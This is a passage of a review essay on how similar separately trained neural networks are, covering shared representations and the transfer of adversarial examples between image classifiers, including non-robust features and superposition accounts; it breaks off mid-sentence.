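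The Clock and the Pizza may be versions of one algorithm, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). The paper relates both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 is 14. The modulus, 59, is prime, so it can't be split into smaller factors in this way, but an approximate version works. A unit with frequency 15 responds similarly to numbers that are 59/15, or about 3.93, apart, so a group of such units narrows the answer down to about every fourth number. Groups with other frequencies narrow it down to numbers with other spacings, and the correct answer is the number that all the groups have in common. The same pattern appeared in a Clock network and in one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza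 networks.

Whether these networks learn the same algorithm thus depends on how much detail we include. They all combine several frequencies, but which frequencies they use depends on the seed, and how they combine them depends largely on the architecture. The course of training can also make networks differ. In *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference talk, Dmitry Manning-Coe used three tasks, including modular addition, to compare networks that learned steadily with networks that memorised the training data first and generalised much later. Both kinds learned the same features, but one could encode them up to ten times as efficiently as the other.

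### Sparse features

Nobody can yet fully reverse-engineer a large model, so researchers often look for its features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to rebuild the first one's activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction corresponds to an attribute a person would recognise.

Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a variety of models and found that the sparse features often aligned better between vision and language models than the original activations did. They suggest that every capable model detects roughly the same attributes in an input, such as wheels or the colour red, but weights them differently. This would also explain shared neighbourhoods, because two inputs with many attributes in common would be close together in every model, even though the exact distances vary.

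They also found that text models agreed better about common words than about rare ones. This suggests that the noise in a word's representation shrinks with the square root of the word's frequency, so a word four times as common has half the noise. Language models trained from different random seeds also agree sooner about frequent tokens than about rare ones.

However, the features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its own random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data with different seeds, and got different sets of features. If a feature of one model is missing from another model's dictionary, the second model may still have it, and a different autoencoder might have found it. This is less of a problem for Bangachev and colleagues' comparison, which measures how similar inputs are to one another and doesn't require the dictionaries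 to have the same entries.

### Similar representations and similar functions

Models with similar representations can still give different answers. Usama and Chang found that their models were more alike on the hard problems, which at most four of the 14 solved, than on the easy ones, which at least ten solved. CKA was 0.897 on the hard problems and 0.830 on the easy ones. With only about 200 problems in each group, these raw scores are close to what chance could produce, but the neighbour measure was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 against 0.584. In mathematics, however, the models were more alike on the easy problems. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways.

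Networks can also compute the same function with nearly uncorrelated representations, as the XOR networks did. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 proof by Braun, Grant and Saxe that similarity of function and similarity of representation can be completely unrelated in deep linear networks. Even an input's nearest neighbour in a layer can change while the function stays the same. Suppose a layer has two ReLU units, and three inputs produce the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first input's nearest neighbour is the second. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the activations become (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 2). The first input's nearest neighbour is now the third.

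Two networks could therefore compute the same function and share few neighbours. When trained networks do share them, something besides the function must have favoured similar representations. Small weights and the noise in SGD can both do this in simplified networks (Theiss et al.; Ziyin and Chuang). We can't tell from the comparisons of vision and language models whether either is responsible, because all of those models are transformers trained with some variant of gradient descent.

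## How often do adversarial examples transfer from one network to another?

Separately trained networks give similar answers on ordinary images, and their representations partly match. Adversarial examples let us check whether the networks also fail on the same unusual inputs. Researchers alter images to fool a source network, then count how many of the altered images a receiving network gets wrong. Published transfer rates for image classifiers range from nearly zero to nearly 100%, and much of this variation comes from how researchers set up the test.

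### What counts as transfer

An untargeted attack succeeds if the receiving network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives the wrong class the attacker chose. With 1,000 classes, 999 answers count as success in an untargeted attack, but only one does in a targeted attack.

The choice of images matters too. A receiving network that is right on 75% of ordinary images would show a transfer rate of about 25% even if the adversarial changes had no effect on it. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, avoid this by using only images that both networks classify correctly and whose altered versions fool the source. Write F₁ for the source network, F₂ for the receiving network, x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and y for the correct label. Their transfer rate is then

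P( F₂(x′) ≠ y, given that F₁(x) = F₂(x) = y and F₁(x′) ≠ y )

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a recent benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), does not follow this definition and counts every wrong answer as a successful transfer. One of its receiving networks, which had been trained to resist attacks, was wrong on 39.7% of the images under a weak attack and on 41.9% under a much stronger one. The network would probably have misclassified most of these images without any attack.

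Some papers give the size of the changes as a budget ε, and others as a root-mean-square change, a kind of average over all the pixel values.

### Handwritten digits

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported how often the smallest changes that fooled one network also fooled another. The changes had a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Examples made on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units fooled a network with layers of 200 units 6.6% of the time, while examples made on the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Larger random noise fooled neither network.

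A second experiment separated the effect of the training images from that of the architecture. The researchers split the training set into two halves of 30,000 images, trained networks on each, and attacked test images that none of the networks had seen. They then enlarged the changes to 0.1 and tried again:

| What differed between the networks | Transfer rate, smallest changes | Transfer rate, enlarged changes |
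|---|---|---|
| Layer sizes | 6–26% | 96–98% |
| Training images | 6–8% | 27–43% |
| Both | 5–8% | 22–50% |

Random noise caused errors on 2–3% of the images, about the networks' usual error rate. The enlarged adversarial changes transferred almost perfectly between networks trained on the same images. They transferred much less well between networks trained on different images, but the error rate was still 27–43%, far higher than with random noise. Networks can therefore share weaknesses even when they share no training images, though both sets of training images came from the same collection of digits and had the same statistical patterns.

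Larger changes transfer more often because the smallest successful change moves an image only just across the source network's decision boundary. If the receiving network's boundary is slightly further away in that direction, the smallest change leaves the image on the correct side of it, but a larger one can move the image across both boundaries.

### A wrong class or a chosen wrong class

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported the first large test on photographs. The test used five ImageNet networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 images that all five classified correctly. With untargeted attacks, 61–95% of the examples made on one network fooled another. With targeted attacks, the source network assigned the chosen class every time, but another network did so for only 0–4% of the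 images.

The changes to the images were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0–255 scale. Random noise alone of that size made the networks misclassify 14–33% of the images, so some of the untargeted errors may come from general damage to the image rather than a specific weakness the networks share. When Liu and colleagues used changes of only 1.2 to 1.6, which still fooled the source network every time, the untargeted transfer rate fell to 0–16%.

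Some altered images lead several networks to the same chosen class, but attacking one network usually doesn't produce them. Liu and colleagues attacked four networks at once, looking for a single altered image that would push all of them towards the chosen class. A fifth network, not used in the attack, then gave that class for 11–46% of the images. The changes were somewhat larger, at about 30, but changes of this size had not helped single-network attacks.

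Some of these examples even worked on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose architecture and training data Liu and colleagues did not know. Of the targeted examples made on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the image's true content, and 18% received labels close to the target class. For targeted examples made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Clarifai used its own set of labels, so the researchers had to judge by eye which ones were close to the target.

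### Transfer within and between architecture families

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 18 ImageNet networks from seven families, or 306 ordered pairs of source and receiving network. When they used an untargeted attack with many small steps, the transfer rate was close to 100% between ResNets of different depths, among the DenseNets, and between the two VGG networks. Rates between families could be much lower. Su and colleagues suggest that an attacker could identify a hidden network's architecture by checking which family's adversarial examples fool it.

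Examples made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the exception and fooled networks of every family. Su and colleagues suggest that the other designs descend from VGG's plain stack of convolutions, though they did not test this. Examples made on VGG-16 usually fooled Inception-v2, but those made on Inception-v2 did not transfer well to VGG, so a low transfer rate in one direction is weak evidence that two networks have little in common.

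The near-perfect transfer rates within families depended on a very large perturbation budget. If Su and colleagues scaled pixel values from 0 to 1, as their formulas suggest, ε = 0.3 allowed each value to change by up to about 77 out of 255. Some of the gap between families may also come from differences in input size. Resizing an adversarial example can stop it from fooling a network, so the researchers cropped images or added a white border when two networks took different sizes.

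Liu and colleagues had found that adversarial examples made on one ResNet did not consistently transfer better to other ResNets than to VGG-16 or GoogLeNet. But they tested only five networks and used a different attack, and later work on more architectures supports Su and colleagues' finding that examples transfer better within an architecture family.

How often adversarial examples transfer depends heavily on the attack, and the most effective attack on the source network is often not the one that transfers best. Su and colleagues found that single-step attacks transferred better than attacks with many steps. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) suggested the same after comparing attacks on networks that included two copies of Inception v3 with different starting weights and data orders. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a single-step attack on ResNet-50 fooled that network on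 49% of the images and VGG-16 on 55%. An attack with ten smaller steps fooled ResNet-50 on nearly all of the images but VGG-16 on only 37%. Many small steps can follow details of the source network's loss that the other network lacks.

### Universal perturbations

Each adversarial example so far used a change designed for one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change that would fool a network on most images. They started with no change and went through a set of 10,000 training images. Whenever the current change failed to fool the network on an image, they added the smallest further change that would, then reduced the total if it exceeded the permitted size. They repeated this until the change fooled the network on most of the set.

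The resulting change, which moved no pixel value by more than 10 out of 255, altered the network's answer on 78–94% of new images, depending on the network. It also altered the answers of networks with other architectures on 39–74% of images. Changes computed on VGG again transferred best, with the one from VGG-19 altering every other network's answers on at least 53% of images. These figures count any altered answer, including a switch from one wrong class to another, so they are not directly comparable with the other transfer rates.

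A change that works on thousands of images and on other architectures can't depend on the details of any one image, or entirely on the details of one network. But going through the images in a different order produced a different change, and five changes computed for GoogLeNet were nearly at right angles to one another.

### How many directions two networks share

If one network has many independent directions that lead to errors, another network is more likely to share some of them. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted these directions for networks trained on handwritten digits.

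Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a small step of length 1 in direction r, the loss rises by about g · r. The rise is largest along the gradient itself, where it equals |g|. Now look for k directions at right angles to one another, each of which achieves at least a fraction α of this maximum. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of g · r for all these directions add up to at most |g|². Each square is at least α²|g|², so

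k ≤ 1/α²

If a fifth of the maximum rise is enough to fool the network, there can be up to 25 such directions. Tramèr and colleagues proved that this upper limit can always be reached if the image has at least that many pixel values.

One test used two fully connected networks of different depths. For an average image, about 44 directions of change fooled the source network, and about 25 of those also fooled the receiving network. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the source network 99% of the time and the receiving network 89% of the time. The two networks therefore shared a region of errors around a typical image, rather than a few scattered points.

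Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions, about 2 out of 15, but random mixtures still fooled the receiving network 63% of the time. In both experiments the changes had a length of 5, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.18 for an image of 784 pixels. That is three times the smallest changes in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Fewer directions would work if the changes were smaller.

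Tramèr and colleagues measured how far an image can move before it reaches each network's boundary, the point where that network's answer changes. In the adversarial direction, the source network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the two networks' boundaries were only 0.32 apart, so a change of length 5 usually crosses both boundaries. For most pairs of models they tested, the boundaries were also closer to each other than to the image in random directions and in the direction of another class, neither of which came from a search for errors.

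Liu and colleagues found that different networks' gradients on photographs were almost at right angles. Even so, a large change to an image can raise a second network's loss substantially, because it needs only a small component along that network's gradient. Around the one image they plotted, the decision boundaries of all five networks had similar shapes, but VGG-16 also had a small pocket of wrong answers close to the image that the other networks lacked. An attack that stopped in this pocket would fool only VGG-16, which may partly explain why very small changes transfer so badly.

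### The same mistake or a different one

An untargeted transfer rate counts any wrong answer from the receiving network, so it doesn't show whether the two networks made the same mistake. If the source network classifies an altered cat image as a dog and the receiving network classifies it as a frog, the example has transferred, but the networks may have responded to different patterns. If both classify it as a dog, they may have responded to the same pattern, as the explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) would predict.

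Waseda and colleagues sorted the errors in this way for networks trained on three ten-class image datasets. Most transferred examples caused the same mistake in both networks. The rate of same mistakes rose and fell almost exactly with the overall transfer rate, and both were highest for networks from the same architecture family.

Agreement on the wrong class is weaker evidence of a shared solution when the attack is untargeted. Cats resemble dogs more than they resemble trucks, so two networks could easily mistake a damaged cat image for a dog even if the attack added nothing dog-like. Targeting a randomly chosen class largely avoids this problem. In one such experiment on CIFAR-10, 4,586 examples fooled a ResNet-18, and 676 of them (15%) also fooled a VGG-16. Both networks gave the same wrong class for 426 of those 676 examples (63%), compared with about 11% if the VGG-16 had picked among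 the nine wrong classes at random.

When Waseda and colleagues made the examples on ResNet-18 and a DenseNet together, the share of same mistakes rose to 80% and the transfer rate rose to 35%. But the examples fooled ResNet-18 on 60% of the images, down from 92%. Searching for errors that several networks share seems to miss some that are specific to one network.

Liu and colleagues also observed shared mistakes among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When untargeted examples made on VGG-16 fooled both VGG-16 and another network, the two networks gave the same wrong class 17–23% of the time. Random choices would agree only about 0.1% of the time, though many ImageNet classes closely resemble each other, such as similar breeds of dog.

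Even two networks with the same architecture and starting weights, differing only in later random choices such as the order of the data, made different mistakes on around 20% of the examples from a targeted single-step attack on STL-10, a collection of somewhat larger pictures. Larger changes to the images led the networks to make the same mistake more often, but did not reduce the different mistakes. With access to both networks, Waseda and colleagues could alter over 90% of CIFAR-10 images so that each network put the same altered image in a different chosen class.

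### Current architectures

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. They made untargeted examples on a ResNet-50 from 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with a budget of ε = 16/255. This budget is common in transfer tests but is four times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet. The table gives the share of altered images that each network misclassified under three attacks. The first is the plain attack with ten steps. The second adds momentum, so each step also follows the direction of earlier ones. The third, GRA, also uses gradients at nearby images.

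| Receiving network | Plain | Momentum | GRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 36.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% |
| MobileNet-v2 (convolutional) | 33.6% | 53.4% | 83.5% |
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 17.7% | 37.4% | 81.9% |
| Visformer (transformer) | 14.4% | 26.2% | 72.9% |
| Swin (transformer) | 15.7% | 28.1% | 70.9% |
| PiT (transformer) | 11.7% | 22.5% | 61.9% |
| ViT (transformer) | 7.5% | 14.5% | 46.3% |

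All three attacks fooled ResNet-50 itself at least 97% of the time. The examples consistently transferred less often to transformers than to convolutional networks, but a better attack raised the rate for ViT from 7.5% to 46.3%. Any single transfer rate is therefore at best a lower limit on how many errors two networks share. Transfer also depends on the source network's architecture. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that examples made on the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T fooled networks such as MLP-Mixer more often than examples made on convolutional networks did.

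None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the seed. Hwang, Han and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, did so as part of a study of 69 ImageNet networks, all with accuracies between 79% and 83%. They used ε = 8/255 and only images that both networks classified correctly, averaged the transfer rate in the two directions, and took its logarithm. Converting their average scores back into percentages gives these typical transfer rates:

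| What differed between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Training recipe, such as data augmentation or type of supervision | 26% | 31% |
| Architecture (average over all 69 networks) | 15% | 15% |

When two runs differ in their starting weights, about two thirds of the adversarial examples made on one network also fool the other at this budget. The result is almost the same for a convolutional network and a transformer.

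Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture makes networks more different than training does, but this understates the role of training in their own results, because their 69 networks differ in training recipe as well as architecture. For ResNet-50, changing the recipe alone reduces the transfer rate by a factor of about 2.6, and also changing the architecture reduces it by a further factor of only 1.7. For ViT-S, the two factors are about equal. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the training objective also matters a great deal. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples hardly transferred between networks trained on labels and networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of images.

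## Do adversarial examples transfer because networks learn the same features from the data?

About two thirds of the adversarial examples made on one ResNet-50 also fool another ResNet-50 trained from different starting weights. The best-known explanation is that both networks have learned the same patterns from the data, including faint ones that a tiny change to an image can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. On their account, an attacker who gets a network to label a cat "dog" has added a pattern that predicts "dog" in ordinary photographs, so any other network that relies on the same pattern will make the same mistake.

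### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in it is. They shift and scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

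where E is the average over images and their labels. A useful feature therefore tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still predicts the label after the worst change δ that the perturbation budget allows:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature is useful, but this second average is negative for it. Suppose two features both score 0.5 in the first formula. If the permitted changes can lower the first feature's score by only 0.2, its score is still 0.3 and it is robust. If they can lower the second feature's score by 2, its score drops to −1.5, so it points to the wrong class and is non-robust.

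Ordinary training only minimises the loss, and a non-robust feature can lower it just as well as a robust one. Gradient descent may even favour non-robust features. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves this for simplified data in which the robust features are sparse and the non-robust ones are dense.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes contain useful features by training a new network on images labelled according to those changes. They first trained a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a class t and used PGD to alter the image until the network assigned it to t. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the total change had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or about 2 out of 255 for a typical colour value. They labelled the altered image t, so an image that still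 looked like a bird might be labelled a cat. Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels.

If the changes had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned nothing about real photographs. In fact it did far better than guessing, which gives about 10%:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine groups of ImageNet classes |
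|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random labels, the visible content of a picture doesn't predict its new label. With fixed labels, each picture gets the label of the next class in the list, so every bird is labeled "cat". The fixed version is the stronger test, although its accuracy is lower. A network could fit those labels perfectly by learning that things shaped like birds are called cats, and it would then get nearly every real bird wrong. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained scored 43.7% against the true labels and only 16.2% against the shifted ones, which means it often relied on the faint patterns even though the visible shapes predicted the training labels just as well.

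They also built the fixed set with a robust network, which is trained on adversarial examples so that small changes to an input alter its output less. The permitted changes were too small to alter this network's classifications, so they should have added few predictive non-robust features. A new network trained on this set scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, which label birds as cats, for example.

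The size of the effect varies a lot with the details of the experiment. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 46.8% accuracy with random labels and 21.9% with fixed ones. The second figure is about twice the accuracy of guessing but half the original result.

### Leaking robust features

Small changes to an image can shift a robust feature slightly, though they can't reverse it, and with random labels a slight shift may be enough to learn from. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* with ten provably robust features of a linear classifier. A linear model that used only these features and trained on the randomly relabelled set reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The matching figure for a deep network is 63.3%, not the 88% Goh cites, which is the accuracy on the ImageNet classes.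 Leakage would then explain at least a quarter of the deep network's improvement over guessing, and could explain more, since a deep network can use robust features that a linear model can't.

On the set with fixed labels, the same test gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that they designed the fixed set to rule out leakage. Their example is a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attack can shift by 0.1. Under random labels, the average product of the feature and the label starts at 0, and the attack raises it to 0.1. The feature then weakly predicts the label, in the same direction as on ordinary images. If the two labels are swapped, the average starts at −1 and the attack can raise it only to −0.9. A network that learned this feature would mistake cats for dogs and dogs for cats on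 ordinary images. So leakage weakens the result for random labels, but it can't explain why networks trained on the fixed set do better than guessing.

### From useful patterns to transfer

Another objection, from Eric Wallace, is that the relabelled set merely passes on what the first network has learned, much as distillation does. If a mediocre network labels every picture with a green background as a frog, a second network trained on those labels will associate green with frogs, which will help it a little on real photographs. Engstrom and colleagues accept the comparison but point out that the second network can do well on real images only if the features it learns are predictive, which is what they claim.

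I think this answers the part of the objection about whether the features are useful, but explaining transfer this way also requires that networks learn the same features from ordinary images. The experiment shows only that a second network can learn the first one's non-robust features when someone has planted them in its training images.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation on five architectures. They trained each one on the set with fixed labels, which was made with a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They also trained each architecture normally and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. The architectures that were more accurate after training on the set with fixed labels were also fooled more often, and the same was true of targeted attacks. We would expect this if some architectures are more likely than others to learn the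 ResNet-50's non-robust features. But five architectures is a small sample, and those most similar to a ResNet-50 might score higher on both measures for some other reason.

The account allows for other kinds of adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran built some that don't transfer, and a new network trained on them learns little. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), which revisits the relabelled sets, calls examples that use no predictive pattern "adversarial bugs".

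If vulnerability comes from features in the data, then removing those features should make ordinary training produce more robust networks. Explanations based on the architecture or the training method don't make this prediction. To test it, Ilyas and colleagues started from a randomly chosen image and altered it until a robust network's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to a given training image. The new image kept the features that the robust network used, while everything else came from the random image and so had no connection with the label. Networks trained normally on such images classified 85.4% of ordinary test images correctly. Under an attack of length 0.25, they classified 48.2% correctly, compared with 4.5% for networks trained on the original images. At length 0.5, the figures were 21.9% and zero. Changing only the data removed part of the vulnerability, though a network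 trained directly on adversarial examples still classified 70.9% correctly at length 0.5.

### Other training objectives

If non-robust features are real patterns in the data, we might expect them to help networks that learn in other ways. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tested this with sets of images that kept only the robust or only the non-robust features of a network trained on labels. The researchers trained new networks on each set, some with labels and some without. The methods without labels included contrastive learning, where the matching pair was two distorted versions of one picture, and diffusion, where a network learns to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained on ordinary images.

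On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, networks trained with labels kept 88% of the normal accuracy on the robust set and 65% on the non-robust set. Diffusion networks kept 86% on the robust set but only 14% on the non-robust set. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one training objective and carry little information for others.

The comparison puts the non-robust features at somewhat of a disadvantage. The researchers could change an image without limit to make the robust set, so its pictures visibly resemble their class. They limited the changes in the non-robust set to a length of 0.5, so each picture still looks like the unrelated image it started from. Training with labels rewards a network for using the faint pattern these changes add. Without labels, training does little to favor the pattern over the clearly visible objects, and contrastive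 training deliberately distorts the pictures, which could erase the pattern.

Non-robust features can be useful to a contrastive network if they come from one. When the researchers made the non-robust set by starting from noise and attacking a contrastive network, contrastive training on the set gave 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while training with labels gave 18.7%. So the training objective strongly influences which faint patterns a network uses. This limits the account but doesn't refute it, since Engstrom and colleagues had already said that they don't attribute adversarial examples purely to the dataset, and that some useful features may be learnable only by certain architectures.

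Part of the gap between objectives also comes from the attack. An attack on the contrastive loss reduced a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 78.5% to 70.3%. An attack that instead pushed the image's representation as far as possible from the original reduced it to 33.2%, and a direct attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.8%.

Springer and colleagues also suggest that many non-robust features are small parts of patterns that people recognise too, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless artefacts. To test this, they showed images containing only robust features to networks trained on the set with fixed labels, whose only helpful features are non-robust. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing. They scored 22–24% on the nine ImageNet groups, where guessing gives 11%, but only 11–14% on CIFAR-10,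 where it gives 10%. If the suggestion is right, it would be less surprising that separate networks share non-robust features, because they would acquire them while learning what a dog looks like.

### Nearly linear networks

Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained by current methods all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. A linear classifier learns similar weights from different samples of the data, so an attack on one network would push the others in much the same direction.

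Two networks need not resemble each other closely for adversarial examples to transfer. For example, two linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 images might have weights that all have the same size m, with signs that agree for 60% of the 3,072 colour values. An attack on the first with ε = 8/255 shifts its weighted sum by about 96m. In the second, 60% of the changes push the sum the same way and 40% push it the opposite way, so it shifts by a fifth as much, about 19m. Random changes of the same size would typically shift the sum by less than 2m.

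If this explanation is right, a linear classifier should make the same mistakes as a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep network for handwritten digits and tested them on two simpler models. One was a linear classifier. The other was much less linear, because it responds only to images close to a stored pattern. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the less linear model, the figure was 54.3%. Two wrong answers would agree by chance about 11% of the time, so even the second model's mistakes had a good deal in common with the deep network's.

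The relabelling experiment is consistent with the idea that adversarial examples transfer because networks all approximate one linear classifier. If we push images along a linear classifier's weights and relabel them, a new linear classifier can learn those weights from the changes, and they will work on ordinary images. The evidence against the linear explanation comes from deeper networks and harder data. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks are almost at right angles to each other, which is hard to reconcile with a shared linear classifier. Ilyas and colleagues add that less linear networks have not turned out to be more robust.

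### Shared decision boundaries

Shared adversarial directions can also follow from the mere fact that two classifiers fit the same data. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved this for linear classifiers, and the core of the argument is short. As before, reverse the sign of every input from the second class, so that a classifier w is right whenever w·x > 0. The maximum-margin classifier ŵ is always a sum of training examples with weights αᵢ that are never negative. For any other w that classifies every training example correctly,

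w · ŵ = Σ αᵢ (w · xᵢ) > 0

because every term w·xᵢ is positive. Subtracting enough of ŵ from an input therefore makes w·x negative. This holds for every classifier that fits the data, so they all have at least this adversarial direction in common.

Charles and colleagues extend the result to linear classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source. With high probability, these classifiers share an adversarial direction that works on most of both training sets. Charles and colleagues also cover two-layer ReLU networks whose output weights are never negative. In such a network, the inputs assigned to one of the two classes form a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Moving far enough in the direction from a training example inside the region to one outside it changes the network's answer for every input in the region. If some input could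 move that way forever without leaving, then by convexity the first example could too, but it leaves by the time it reaches the second. The same direction therefore works against every network of this kind that classifies the two examples correctly.

The proofs make no assumption about the training procedure, so the explanation predicts that classifiers found by guess and check should share these directions just as much as those found by gradient descent. But the proofs put no limit on the size of the change. They allow adding the difference between a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 7, which a person would notice at once, so they don't explain why tiny changes transfer. Ilyas and colleagues propose that non-robust features explain this, and that the many shared directions Tramèr and colleagues counted correspond to features both networks use in a similar way.

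Charles and colleagues also predict that adversarial examples should transfer more easily from a complicated classifier to a simple one than the reverse. They trained 50 convolutional networks and 50 linear classifiers, each on 10,000 randomly chosen handwritten digits. Adversarial examples transferred between networks and between linear classifiers, even though the training images differed. Examples made on the networks also fooled the linear classifiers much more often than random noise did, but those made on the linear classifiers fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise. This asymmetry is also a problem for the linear explanation, because if a deep network closely resembled a linear classifier, attacks should transfer in both directions.

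### Superposition

A third rival looks inside the network. In a layer with n units, at most n directions can all be at right angles to one another. A network can represent more than n features if it lets their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Let feature i have the direction vᵢ, of length 1, and the activation aᵢ. The network reads feature j as

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is the interference. It is usually small, because only a few features are active in any ordinary image. An attacker can activate many at once. If 50 features each overlap with feature j by 0.2, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the reading, as much as if feature j were fully present.

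Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples reduced both the vulnerability and the superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders to count active features in ResNet-18, and found that PGD adversarial examples activated about 351 features in the last group of layers, compared with 126 for ordinary images. This is consistent with attacks working through interference between features, but they could not change the amount of superposition in a real network to test whether its vulnerability changed.

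For such attacks to transfer, the same features must overlap in both networks. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, explain how the data could cause this. Interference is most harmful between features that often occur together, so training tends to move their directions apart and lets features that rarely occur together overlap. Networks trained on similar data would then learn similar arrangements. These arrangements can differ by a rotation of all the directions together, because the best attack depends only on the dot products between directions, which rotation doesn't change.

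They tested this on an artificial task in which networks with only two hidden units had to report which of seven classes had the most evidence in the input. When the inputs were independent, networks with different seeds arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of adversarial examples transferred. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

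These results distinguish superposition from the non-robust feature account. The networks all had to use the same inputs to solve the task, and they were more than 95% accurate, so learning the same features was not enough for attacks to transfer. The networks also had to pack those features together in the same way. If superposition is the cause, a network with more dimensions should also be less vulnerable, even when trained on the same data. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the artificial network as many hidden units as classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts.

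The evidence from photographs is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores, using five seeds for each width. The pattern of overlaps between classes was similar across seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10, and similar classes such as cat and dog lay closer together. They also tested how well these overlaps predicted an attack's side effects, meaning changes in the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that made the network label a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". With two units in the narrow layer for the ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but accuracy on ordinary images was only 58.7%. With ten units, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16, so overlap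 between classes explains little of how attacks work on the more accurate network.

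## Can an adversarial example be peculiar to one network?

When two ResNet-50 networks differ only in their starting weights, about a third of the adversarial examples made on one fail to fool the other. Some may fail only because the second network's decision boundary lies a little further away in the same direction. Others may exploit errors that only the first network makes. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched directly for such errors.

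### Searching for errors that do not transfer

Nakkiran trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more from fresh random starting weights. Call the attacked network f and the others f₁ to f₁₀. For an image with the correct label y and a chosen wrong class t, the search looks for an altered image x′ that lowers

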